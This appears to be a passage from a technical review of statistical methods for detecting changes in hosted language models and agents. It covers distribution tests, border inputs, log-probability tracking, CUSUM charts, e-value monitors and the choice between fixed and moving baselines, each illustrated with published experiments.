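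Simpler summaries of a text can also work. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) computes features such as word count, sentiment and vocabulary variety for every text, then compares each feature's distribution at two dates with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of March's texts and 55% of April's have fewer than 100 words, the gap at 100 words is 15 percentage points.

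They mixed texts from an old OpenAI model with texts from its successor to imitate a change that happens while the operator is still collecting texts. With 11,000 texts in each collection, comparing word counts alone distinguished 97% of the pairs whose mixtures differed by 3 percentage points, but none of those that differed by 2. With 22,000 texts, it distinguished 84% of the pairs that differed by 2 points. This requires a lot of text, but some real faults affect only part of the traffic. Chauvin and colleagues mention infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

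If twelve independent features are each tested at the 5% level, there is a 46% chance that at least one shows a spurious change. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. After this correction, Dima and colleagues could still detect every 4-point difference with 11,000 texts, without choosing the best feature in advance.

Their last experiment supports testing for change in either direction. They had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews, then another 3,000 after adding a line to its system prompt that told it to ignore the statement that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever". Individual reviews looked ordinary, but average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.58 to 0.42, far more than chance would explain. A matching line about "the brightest and happiest LLM ever" also lowered it, to 0.48, so an operator who tested only for the expected rise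 would have missed the change.

Short answers are much cheaper. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from a small set of letters, numbers or colours. Models asked for a random number have favourites, and the favourites differ from model to model. The test sends five such prompts 50 times each and uses a chi-squared test to compare the counts for each prompt with 1,000 stored answers. It then combines the five p-values:

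$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_j\right)\right], \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan T$$

With this Cauchy combination, one strongly affected prompt can make the combined p-value small on its own. If four prompts give p = 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001, the first four contribute nothing to $T$, which is about 64, and the combined p is 0.005.

Miao and colleagues tested all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models, including current ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. The average combined p-value was between 0.001 and 0.0001 for most substitutions. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced. They designed the test to catch resellers who serve a different model from the one they advertise, but the same counts can compare one endpoint at two dates. A complete change of model is easy to detect, though,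 so the results are little evidence of how well five such prompts would detect light fine-tuning.

### Border inputs

To detect smaller changes from text, an operator can choose prompts on which the model is almost undecided. Chauvin and colleagues call these border inputs. If the model's two leading candidates for the next token have scores $z_1$ and $z_2$, and all others are far behind, the formula for sampling at temperature $T$ gives the first a probability of

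$$P(1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)/T}}$$

When the scores tie, this is 50% at any temperature. Suppose an update raises $z_1$ by 0.01. At $T = 1$ the probability becomes 50.25%, and detecting the change would take hundreds of thousands of requests. At $T = 0.01$ it becomes 73%, and at $T = 0.002$ it becomes 99.3%, so a model that used to alternate between two answers now nearly always gives the same one. As the temperature falls, the effect of a small update grows without limit on a tied prompt but shrinks to nothing on a prompt with a clear winner. Chauvin and colleagues arrived at the method by working out how detectable a small change in the weights can be in theory.

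Exact ties are common, although they should almost never happen. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to rounding and to unstable serving software, which also make an unchanged system give different answers to the same prompt. To find border inputs, they send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial endpoints, and a search of 2,000 prompts found at least one border input on about three-quarters of 131 endpoints. The search must be repeated for each model, because a border input for one model is no more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for another.

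The simplest test compares the sets of tokens seen at the two dates and raises an alarm if they differ. With few samples, this gives many false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely, three new answers will all be the same a quarter of the time (2 × (½)³) even though nothing has changed. The working version of the method therefore uses five border inputs. For each input, it compares each token's share of three new answers with its share of 50 reference answers, and averages the differences.

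The group checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and counted eight shifts, excluding any that lasted less than four days. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The method doesn't work where a service hides the model's reasoning, because the operator can't see the first token the model produces.

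### Comparing with a reference model

An operator who uses an open-weight model through a provider can also run a trusted copy. Zhu and colleagues' rank-based uniformity test uses such a copy as a reference. For each prompt, the test collects one answer from the provider and 100 from the copy. At each step of an answer, the copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the answer's score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that appear. An answer made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero, and unusual wording scores higher.

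The test then finds where the provider's answer falls among the 100:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{100}\left(\#\{j : s_i > s_{ij}\} + U_i \cdot \#\{j : s_i = s_{ij}\}\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of the provider's answer to prompt $i$, the $s_{ij}$ are the scores of the copy's answers, and $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. An answer that scores above 37 of the copy's 100 answers, with no ties, gets $r_i = 0.37$. If the two models are the same, $r_i$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If the provider has rounded the weights, the $r_i$ will tend to fall in particular parts of that range, and the Cramér–von Mises test, a standard test of uniformity, can detect this over 100 prompts.

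In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, this test usually had more power than MMD for the same number of paid requests. Both tests often caught 4-bit versions of a model but mostly missed 8-bit ones. The prompts came from real conversations and each went to the provider only once, so a provider that wanted to cheat would find it hard to tell them from ordinary traffic. However, generating 100 answers per prompt from the copy takes computing time, and the method can't be used on a closed model.

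Both this test and MMD compare distributions. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes them from checks that run the provider's model and a trusted copy with the same random seed. The two should then make the same random choices, so an auditor can compare them answer by answer, but this requires control over the sampling as well as the weights.

### Token probabilities

If the provider returns token probabilities, an operator can do with a single token. In log-probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues send the prompt "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest candidates. They repeat this $N$ times at each date. For every token $i$ on any of the lists, they average its log-probability at each date, giving $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$, and then average the absolute differences over all $n$ tokens:

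$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

A permutation test turns $S$ into a p-value, as in the example with "Yes". A token near the bottom of the list may appear in one reply but not in the next. Its log-probability in the second reply is then unknown, but it can't be higher than the lowest value on that reply's list, so the method fills in that value. If the list ends at −6.2, every missing token gets −6.2. This is cautious because a token that has dropped much further is treated as having dropped only to −6.2.

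To compare methods fairly, the group built a benchmark called TinyChange, which produces 58 altered versions of a model, ranging from barely different to ruined. It alters the model by fine-tuning it on 1 to 512 examples, deleting some of its weights, or adding random noise to them. Some of the fine-tuning uses LoRA, a technique that uses less compute by training only a small set of added weights. The group applied TinyChange to five open models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. They summarised each method by its area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a comparison with an altered model scores higher than a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the maximum is 1.

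| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking, one prompt | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing with MMD, 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices. The difference in cost is clear, and so is log-probability tracking's lead over MMD. Its lead over the algebra questions is less certain because the two intervals overlap a good deal, but it is clearer for the smallest changes. When the researchers deleted weights, log-probability tracking detected the change well with only about a thousandth of them removed, while the algebra questions needed a sixteenth and MMD needed half. MMD's poor score here doesn't contradict its 77.4% power in Gao and colleagues' tests, because most of the changes in TinyChange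 are deliberately much smaller.

Every method had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA. A single LoRA step moved the weights of one small model about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning, which probably explains most of the difficulty. Log-probability tracking can also miss a change that doesn't affect the first token, such as a setting that makes answers shorter at busy times.

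Border inputs perform almost as well without using any probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tested them on a later version of TinyChange, with nine models and a wider range of alterations, and report an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. For a model fine-tuned for a single step, the AUC was 0.87. MMD, adapted to run at temperature zero, cost $67 a year to reach an AUC of 0.88.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

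At these prices, monitoring a large part of the market is feasible. Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months in 2025, and compared each day's 24 readings with the previous day's. An ordinary 5% test run every hour would produce about 440 false alarms a year per endpoint, so they required $S$ to exceed 1.0 and to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average on that endpoint.

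The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were on open-weight models, which Chauvin and colleagues find notable because users might expect a published model to stay the same. Part of the imbalance arises because about four-fifths of the endpoints they monitored belonged to companies that mainly host open models. But their figures also imply a higher rate at those companies, about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year, compared with 0.3 at OpenAI, xAI and Azure together. None of the suspected changes were on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints.

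Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 were real updates. The researchers wrote to four providers about the earlier cases. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. In one case, at the provider Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the software turns tokens into text. The strict rule must also have missed many small shifts, so 37 is not a good estimate of how often hosted models change. The 37 cases do show that large, lasting and unexplained shifts are fairly common on endpoints whose names stay the same.

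### Agents

Agents, which use tools and act as well as write, may return little text to compare. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests which tool a model picks when several would do equally well, such as three calendar tools with different names. It uses 20 such situations, asks 50 times in each, and shuffles the order of the tools every time. The statistic is the sum of the squared differences between the frequencies of each choice, which is MMD with a kernel that scores 1 for the same choice in the same situation and 0 otherwise. A permutation test that shuffles labels only within each situation gives the p-value. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open models and raised no false alarms when comparing a model with itself.

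Wang and colleagues also added system prompts to models whose weights had not changed, as providers often do. Their test, which is based on tool choice, then reported a difference in 7% of cases, against 67% for MMD and 53% for the rank-based test. They count all of these as false positives, because they want to know whether a provider has swapped the model. An operator monitoring the deployed system's behaviour would count them as correct detections, because a new system prompt is a change in that system. For that purpose, the test based on tool choice missed most of these changes.

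Other agents change because the information they draw on changes. In *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bridgeford and Helm (2026) track a group of agents over time by giving each one a position on a shared map at each date. They ask every agent the same questions several times at each date, turn each answer into an embedding, and average the embeddings for each question. This produces a table for each agent at each date, with one row per question. The distance between two tables measures how differently two agents answered, or how much one agent's answers changed between two dates. With 99 agents and 14 dates, there are 1,386 tables. A standard technique called multidimensional scaling represents each table as a point in a few dimensions, matching the distances between tables as closely as possible. An agent whose answers have not changed should stay in roughly the same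 place.

To test a single agent, the method measures how far the agent's point moved between the two dates. It then shuffles the agent's answers between the dates, places the shuffled versions on the same map, and checks how often they end up at least that far apart. In simulations, this gave a false alarm rate of 5% to 10% instead of the intended 5%. Using one part of the answers to draw the map and another to run the test brought the rate back to about 5%, but lost some power. To test a group, the method compares the group's cloud of points at the two dates, then swaps the dates at random for each agent and recalculates. This version kept the false alarm rate at 5% and takes far less computing.

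Bridgeford and Helm tried the method on 99 simulated members of the US Congress. Each was the same small language model with access to one politician's tweets up to a given date, so any change in its answers had to come from the tweets. They asked 100 questions each about public health, general politics, and sweets and chocolate, at 14 dates from 2018 to 2024. The sweets questions served as a control, since a flaw in the method or a general drift in tone would appear in those answers too.

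The agents' answers changed on all three topics, but the timing differed. On public health, the largest shifts clustered in the first two years of the Covid-19 pandemic, with a rank correlation of 0.51 between the size of a shift and its closeness to that period (p = 0.014). The correlation was 0.34 on politics (p = 0.11) and 0.01 on sweets. The contrast between health and sweets is convincing, but the one between health and politics is weaker than it looks, because each correlation rests on only 13 intervals between dates, and 0.51 and 0.34 could easily differ by chance.

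The control questions are useful to any operator whose system looks things up. Without them, the finding that the agents had changed would have been almost uninformative, since they changed on every topic. Bridgeford and Helm call their test "zeroth-order", meaning that it detects only whether behaviour has shifted at all. An agent with a memory is supposed to change as it learns about its user. To spot an abnormal change, the operator would first have to measure how fast the agent normally changes, which the method does not yet do.

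### The cost of sensitivity

A test that can detect one step of fine-tuning will also detect changes that no user would notice. A p-value measures how hard it is to explain a difference by chance, which depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the change. Suppose a system's refusal rate goes from 3.0% to 3.5%. With 1,000 requests at each date, a standard test gives p = 0.53, which is no evidence of a change. With 100,000 requests at each date, the same change gives a p-value of about 3 in 10 billion.

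Some alarms will have causes other than a change in the model. When Zhu and colleagues ran identical models on two kinds of processor, MMD detected a difference in 8% to 14% of trials, although they had set the test's false-alarm rate at 5%. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers ought to disclose any systematic change in output, whatever its cause, because it can affect research that depends on the service. That is a reasonable request, but it doesn't help an operator decide which alarms are worth investigating.

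Reporting the size of the difference next to the p-value helps somewhat. MMD is a distance, so Gao and colleagues could compare it with the distances between known models. They found that the Llama 3 8B that Perplexity was serving in 2024 was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, which is much more informative to an operator than a p-value. But distance in text predicts consequences poorly. On programming problems, differences in MMD accounted for only 39% of the variation in differences in accuracy. Two versions could be far apart in MMD and equally inaccurate, because one wrote plausible code with errors and the other wrote nonsense.

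A non-significant result does not prove that nothing has changed. A p-value of 0.4 may mean that the system is the same, that the sample was too small to detect a change, or that the probes don't cover the behaviour that changed. To show that any change is small enough to accept, the operator needs an equivalence test, with a tolerance fixed in advance.

Chauvin and colleagues suggest using the cheap, sensitive test as a first alarm that triggers a fuller investigation. This is sensible for an operator who can't afford to run hundreds of realistic prompts every hour, but it works only if the operator has already saved baseline answers to those prompts.

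## Monitoring continuously and keeping false alarms rare

An operator who compares March with April at the 5% level accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, once. A monitor makes a new comparison every hour or every day, and each one is another chance to be wrong. If the checks are independent and each has a false-alarm probability $\alpha$, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^n$$

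At $\alpha$ = 5%, this passes one half at the fourteenth check.

A stricter test still produces false alarms, only less often. Factories have long used the three-sigma rule, which raises an alarm when a reading falls more than three standard deviations from its usual average. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, this happens by chance 0.27% of the time, or once in about 370 checks, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*. With hourly checks, an unchanged endpoint would raise a false alarm every 15 days on average, or 24 times a year, and would have a 37% chance of raising at least one in any given week. An operator with 20 such endpoints would average more than one false alarm a day.

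The same thing happens when an operator keeps re-testing data as it accumulates. Usama and Qadir simulated someone trying to confirm that fewer than 2% of decisions had changed, when the true rate was exactly 2%. A standard 5% test, run once after 20,000 observations, wrongly confirmed this in 4.4% of 2,000 runs. Repeating the test after every five observations and stopping at the first pass raised that to 33%. The error here is false reassurance rather than a false alarm, but the cause is the same, since each extra test is another chance for random variation to produce the wrong result.

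Li found a similar effect in what the paper calls the industry default for monitoring a judge model. This method runs a test at the 5% significance level on a rolling window of scores, and repeats it whenever a new score arrives. When the judge never changed, the method raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams with one dataset and 67% with another.

The Bonferroni correction doesn't solve this, because a monitor has no fixed number of tests. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026), a paper on monitoring patients' behaviour, proposes limiting the chance of any false alarm within a moving window of time. An operator could then set a limit of, say, a 5% chance of a false alarm in any 30 days, and use simulation to find the threshold that meets it.

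### False alarms against delay

Two numbers describe a monitor's performance. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, define them in terms of $N$, the check at which the monitor first raises an alarm. The average run length is the expected value of $N$ when nothing ever changes:

$$\text{ARL} = \mathbb{E}_\infty[N]$$

This is the average time between false alarms. The detection delay is the average wait for an alarm after a change at check $\nu$, given that the monitor had not already raised one, for the worst possible $\nu$:

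$$\text{Delay} = \sup_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}_\nu[N-\nu \mid N>\nu]$$

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) counts both in tokens rather than hours, because it looks for the point within an answer where a model starts making things up.

The simplest monitor is the Shewhart chart, named after Walter Shewhart, who wrote a 1931 book on quality control in manufacturing. The operator calculates the average $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of some measurement over a baseline period, and raises an alarm whenever a new reading falls outside

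$$\hat\mu \pm k\hat\sigma$$

The three-sigma rule is the case $k = 3$. The table shows what other values would do with hourly checks and independent normal readings.

| $k$ | Average time between false alarms | Average delay, shift of one standard deviation | Average delay, shift of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 hours | 6 hours | 1 hour |
| 3 | 15 days | 44 hours | 2 hours |
| 4 | 1.8 years | 31 days | 6 hours |

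Widening the limits from three to four standard deviations makes false alarms rare and adds little delay in detecting large changes, but it lengthens the delay for a small change from two days to a month. In their survey of endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues used a rule that required a jump of at least 12 standard deviations, which is essentially a Shewhart chart with very wide limits. Normally distributed readings would never need limits that wide, so the choice suggests that real readings are far from normally distributed.

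### Cumulative sums

A Shewhart chart judges each reading alone. Ten readings in a row that are each one standard deviation too high would be very strange, but none of them crosses a three-sigma limit. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds such deviations up. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives the usual form. Let $y_i$ be the $i$-th reading's distance from the baseline average, in standard deviations. The chart keeps two running totals, one for upward and one for downward shifts:

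$$C_i^+ = \max(0,\; C_{i-1}^+ + y_i - a), \qquad C_i^- = \max(0,\; C_{i-1}^- - y_i - a)$$

It raises an alarm when either total exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance $a$ makes the totals drift back towards zero when nothing has changed. Common settings are $a = 0.5$ and $h = 5$. Suppose the system changes after the second of these readings:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
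| $y_i$ | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| $C_i^+$ | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 5.3 |

The alarm comes at the ninth reading, although no single reading was as much as two standard deviations from the average.

The best allowance for detecting a shift of size $\delta$ is $\delta/2$. This comes from the likelihood ratio, which compares how likely a reading is under the changed distribution with how likely it is under the old one. For normal readings, its logarithm is $\delta(y_i - \delta/2)$, so a CUSUM with $a = \delta/2$ adds up the evidence for a shift of that size. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, notes that no other chart with the same average run length detects that shift sooner.

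Figures from JMP, a statistical software maker, show the gain over a three-sigma Shewhart chart. Each entry is the average number of checks before an alarm.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation four times as fast while giving fewer false alarms, and is slightly slower only on large shifts. This is mostly a good trade-off for language-model endpoints, because a complete change of model is easy to notice with any method and an extra check or two of delay will rarely matter.

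Both charts assume that the operator knows the baseline distribution and that readings are independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that readings from live traffic are not independent, because users respond to earlier answers and each answer becomes part of the context for the next. If readings stay high or low for hours at a time, a CUSUM will count the same chance deviation many times. Sending fixed probes in fresh conversations removes the dependence caused by users, but not the dependence caused by busy servers.

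### Evidence as a gambler's wealth

A newer family of methods needs weaker assumptions. An e-value is a number, never negative, that the operator calculates from data and that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains it as a bet. The operator pays $1 for a ticket that pays out the e-value, so if the system is unchanged, the bet makes no money on average. If the operator keeps betting and stakes everything each time, a starting dollar grows or shrinks to

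$$W_t = e_1 \times e_2 \times \cdots \times e_t$$

Large winnings are evidence of a change. Each bet may depend on earlier results but not on the reading it is about to use. Under that condition, a result called Ville's inequality, which *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) applies to weather forecasts, limits the chance of ever being fooled:

$$P\left(W_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ at any time } t\right) \le \alpha$$

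For $\alpha$ = 5%, the alarm sounds when the gambler's $1 has grown to $20. A gambler with no advantage has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20, because otherwise stopping there would make the game profitable on average. The chance of a false alarm therefore stays at or below 5% however often the operator checks and whenever they stop. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

Suppose a system refuses 3% of a set of probes, and an operator bets that the rate has risen to 6%. Each refusal multiplies the wealth by 0.06/0.03 = 2, and each answer multiplies it by 0.94/0.97 = 0.969. If the rate is still 3%, the average multiplier is 0.03 × 2 + 0.97 × 0.969 = 1, as it must be by definition. If the rate is 6%, the natural logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.012 per probe on average, and the wealth takes about 250 probes to reach $20.

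For scores between 0 and 1, such as a judge's marks, the operator can use

$$e_i = 1 + \lambda_i (x_i - \mu_0)$$

where $\mu_0$ is the baseline average and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, kept small enough that $e_i$ can't go negative. Li uses bets of this form. The scores don't have to follow a normal distribution or any other particular one, but $\mu_0$ has to be right. If the operator estimates it from a small sample and gets it slightly wrong, a monitor that adapts its bets will eventually detect the mistake and report it as a change. Li's monitor for the system itself leaves a margin of 0.05 for this reason.

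An operator who has no preference about direction can bet 50 cents on a rise and 50 cents on a fall. This is valid because the average of several e-values is also an e-value, as *E-values* (2019) emphasises. The operator can also split the dollar across groups of probes. With 10 cents on each of ten groups, a single group that multiplies its stake by 200 brings the total to $20, even if the other nine lose everything.

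#### When the change comes late

A gambler who bets on a change before it happens loses money while waiting. In the refusal example, 1,000 probes of an unchanged system would typically reduce the gambler's dollar to less than a hundredth of a cent. If the refusal rate then doubled, the alarm would take about 1,050 probes to go off instead of 250.

Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new gambler with a new dollar at every check and adding up everybody's money. The total follows a simple rule:

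$$M_n = e_n \times (M_{n-1} + 1), \qquad M_0 = 0$$

The +1 is the newcomer's dollar. When nothing has changed, the total grows by at most $1 per check on average, so it takes at least $1/\alpha$ checks on average to reach $1/\alpha$. The guarantee therefore covers the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one, which is more useful for a monitor that runs for years. Replacing $M_{n-1} + 1$ with the larger of $M_{n-1}$ and 1 gives a version of CUSUM with the same guarantee.

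Suppose the operator sends 100 refusal probes a day. To allow at most one false alarm a month on average, the operator sets the threshold at 3,000, and the monitor would detect the doubled refusal rate after roughly 660 probes, or just under a week. To allow at most one a year, the operator sets the threshold at 36,500, and detection would take roughly 870 probes, or just under nine days. Making false alarms twelve times rarer adds only about two days because the delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold.

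Anytime-valid tests need more observations than an invalid test that reaches the same correct conclusion. In Usama and Qadir's simulation, when the true rate of changed decisions was 1%, an invalid test repeated every five observations took a median of 390 observations to confirm that the rate was below 2%. An anytime-valid test built for that limit needed 1,070, and a more flexible one that works for any limit needed 2,340. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) notes that ordinary p-values may be the better choice when the analyst fixes the whole design in advance. This applies to a monthly check with a fixed sample, but not to a dashboard that people look at all day.

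Li's experiments compare the approaches on the same data, a stream of reference cases that a judge model rescores. Li set both the betting method and Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, to a 10% false-alarm limit. On the first dataset, the betting method gave false alarms in 3% of unchanged streams and detected a real change of judge version in 97% of the streams that had one. Page–Hinkley gave false alarms in 8% of unchanged streams and detected the change only 8% of the time. On the second dataset, the betting method detected the change 83% of the time and Page–Hinkley 40%. One author's comparison on two datasets doesn't prove that the betting method is always better, and CUSUM would probably do better with settings tuned to such a small shift. However, Page–Hinkley also needed 60 extra streams of unchanged data to set its threshold, and few operators have those.

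### Stability Monitor

Leshin and colleagues combine several of these pieces in their probe-based monitor, Stability Monitor, which normally runs every few hours. Each round samples every prompt repeatedly, and the resulting 800 answers form a "fingerprint". The monitor embeds only the first token of each answer, so it misses changes that appear only later in the answer. For a model that reasons before answering, it skips the reasoning and uses the first token of the answer itself. A round usually takes less than ten minutes, but strict rate limits can stretch it to several hours.

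To compare two fingerprints $X$ and $Y$, the monitor calculates the energy distance for each prompt and adds up the results:

$$E = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

The first term is twice the average distance between an old answer and a new one. The other two terms, which are subtracted, are the average distance between two old answers and the average distance between two new ones. If embeddings were single numbers, with old answers at 0 and 1 and new ones at 3 and 4, the result would be 2 × 3 − 1 − 1 = 4. This statistic works like the MMD statistic but uses distances instead of similarities. A permutation test then gives a p-value.

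The monitor compares every new round with the same baseline round in this way. It converts the p-values into e-values and multiplies them, so that several mildly suspicious rounds can together trigger an alarm. One standard conversion is $e = 1/(2\sqrt{p})$. A p-value of 0.01 becomes 5, two of them in a row multiply to 25, and a p-value of 0.5 becomes 0.71, which lowers the product. The conversion makes the monitor somewhat less sensitive, since a single round would need a p-value of 0.0006 to reach an e-value of 20. When the product passes the threshold, the monitor records a change and makes the latest round the new baseline.

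Leshin and colleagues don't state which conversion or threshold they use. They also don't discuss a problem with the shared baseline. If the baseline round happens to be unusual, every later p-value will tend to be low, and multiplying them as if each were independent evidence would overstate the evidence for a change. A larger baseline sample would reduce this risk.

The table gives the results of the controlled tests, which used hourly fingerprints.

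| What they changed | Example | Rounds until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| Serving software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Precision of the weights | 16-bit to 8-bit | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

Each change produced exactly one alarm, and Leshin and colleagues report no false alarms. These results are encouraging evidence of sensitivity, especially the 8-bit result, since other text-based tests mostly miss that change. They are much weaker evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because a handful of short trials can't show whether false alarms would occur once a month or once a year. The temperature result shows the value of accumulating evidence, but detection would take 18 hours with hourly checks, or three days with checks every four hours.

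Fingerprints of Kimi K2 taken from live services in late November 2025 were distinctive enough to identify the provider. The best confirmation of the monitor came in December, when it reported a change at the provider Parasail, whose staff said they had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The near-constant alarms at DeepInfra are harder to use because they don't distinguish individual changes, so the operator learns only that the service is never steady. Leshin and colleagues suggest tracking the share of rounds that raise an alarm and considering another provider if it stays high.

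### Fixed and moving baselines

All of these methods compare current readings with a baseline, and the operator has to choose whether that baseline is fixed or moving. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) studies this choice using Shewhart charts. A fixed baseline keeps the $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ calculated from an initial period, while a moving baseline recalculates them at every step from the most recent $w$ readings.

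The simulation used five agents built on a small OpenAI model, each with its own memory of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and 10, such as those about the weather, had answers that changed from time to time. At each step, every agent put five questions to another agent and could store the replies. Agents that favoured recent memories kept up with the changing answers much better than agents that stuck with what they first learned. The second group's accuracy on those questions fell to about 20%, no better than chance. An operator would therefore want the agents to learn.

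Helm and colleagues used the map of agents from Bridgeford and Helm's work to reduce the whole group's behaviour at each step to one number. With a baseline fixed on steps 100 to 300, the number soon drifted below the lower limit and triggered repeated alarms, though the agents were only learning. With a moving baseline of the previous 200 steps, it stayed mostly within the limits. They did this analysis after the simulation had finished, because the method builds its map from all the time points together. Live monitoring would require fixing the map in advance.

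A moving baseline absorbs any change that happens slowly enough. Even after a sudden and lasting shift, a moving Shewhart chart has only $w$ steps to raise the alarm. After that, the window contains only the new behaviour, and the alarm rate returns to its usual level. An operator shouldn't take a lack of alarms to mean that the system has gone back to normal.

Helm and colleagues conjecture that this dilemma applies to every possible monitor, so none can both tolerate legitimate learning and detect all harmful drift. Their results cover only the charts they studied, under simplifying assumptions, and they have not proved the general claim. An operator may be able to reduce the conflict by using different baselines for different probes. Questions with permanent answers can have a fixed baseline, since an agent that has learned the answers has no good reason to change them, while questions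 about current events need a moving baseline. Helm and colleagues did not test this approach.

Published operating advice tends to favour moving baselines. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends collecting two to four weeks of data and then updating the baseline on a rolling basis, with weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. It lists a baseline set once at deployment among its "anti-patterns" because it "will eventually flag every day as anomalous". Helm and colleagues' simulation supports that warning for agents that learn. But AWS also presents rolling baselines as a way to catch gradual shifts, such as a slowly rising escalation rate, which are the changes they detect least well.

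Keeping both baselines costs little, because the same readings serve for both, and the combination is more informative than either alone.

| Fixed baseline | Moving baseline | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | The system has just changed |
| Alarm | Quiet | The system has moved away from its original behaviour, either gradually or some time ago |
| Quiet | Alarm | A sudden change that is small next to the original variation, or a return to the original behaviour, as after a rollback |

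The two alarms also call for different responses. A moving-baseline alarm is a reason to check what happened today. A fixed-baseline alarm on a learning agent is not an emergency, but somebody should review whether the accumulated change is still acceptable and reset the baseline only if it is. Stability Monitor keeps its baseline fixed until an alarm, then resets it to the latest round without anyone's approval, so an operator who uses this design should also keep the original fingerprint.

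### Measuring the monitor

Few operators know how long their monitor takes to detect a change, or how many changes it misses. *Benchmarking Terminology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (Gaikwad, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, explains that operators can't measure either from production records, because nobody knows exactly when a real problem began and undetected problems leave no record.

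The known cases suggest that developers can be slow to notice degradation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, on the 2025 bugs that degraded some of Claude's answers, says that users began complaining in early August but that their complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation. The company opened an investigation only in late August. In 2026, Anthropic's internal evaluations missed all three problems that had degraded its coding agent, Claude Code (InfoQ, 2026). Staff were using different builds from customers, one bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from changes to the prompt. Meanwhile, a user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her own session files and reported that the agent had shifted from researching before it acted to editing straight away.

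A 3% drop is hard to detect. If it means that the share of tasks completed falls from 80% to 77%, a standard test needs about 2,900 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting it. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce the number needed, but a suite of a few hundred tasks would still usually miss the drop.

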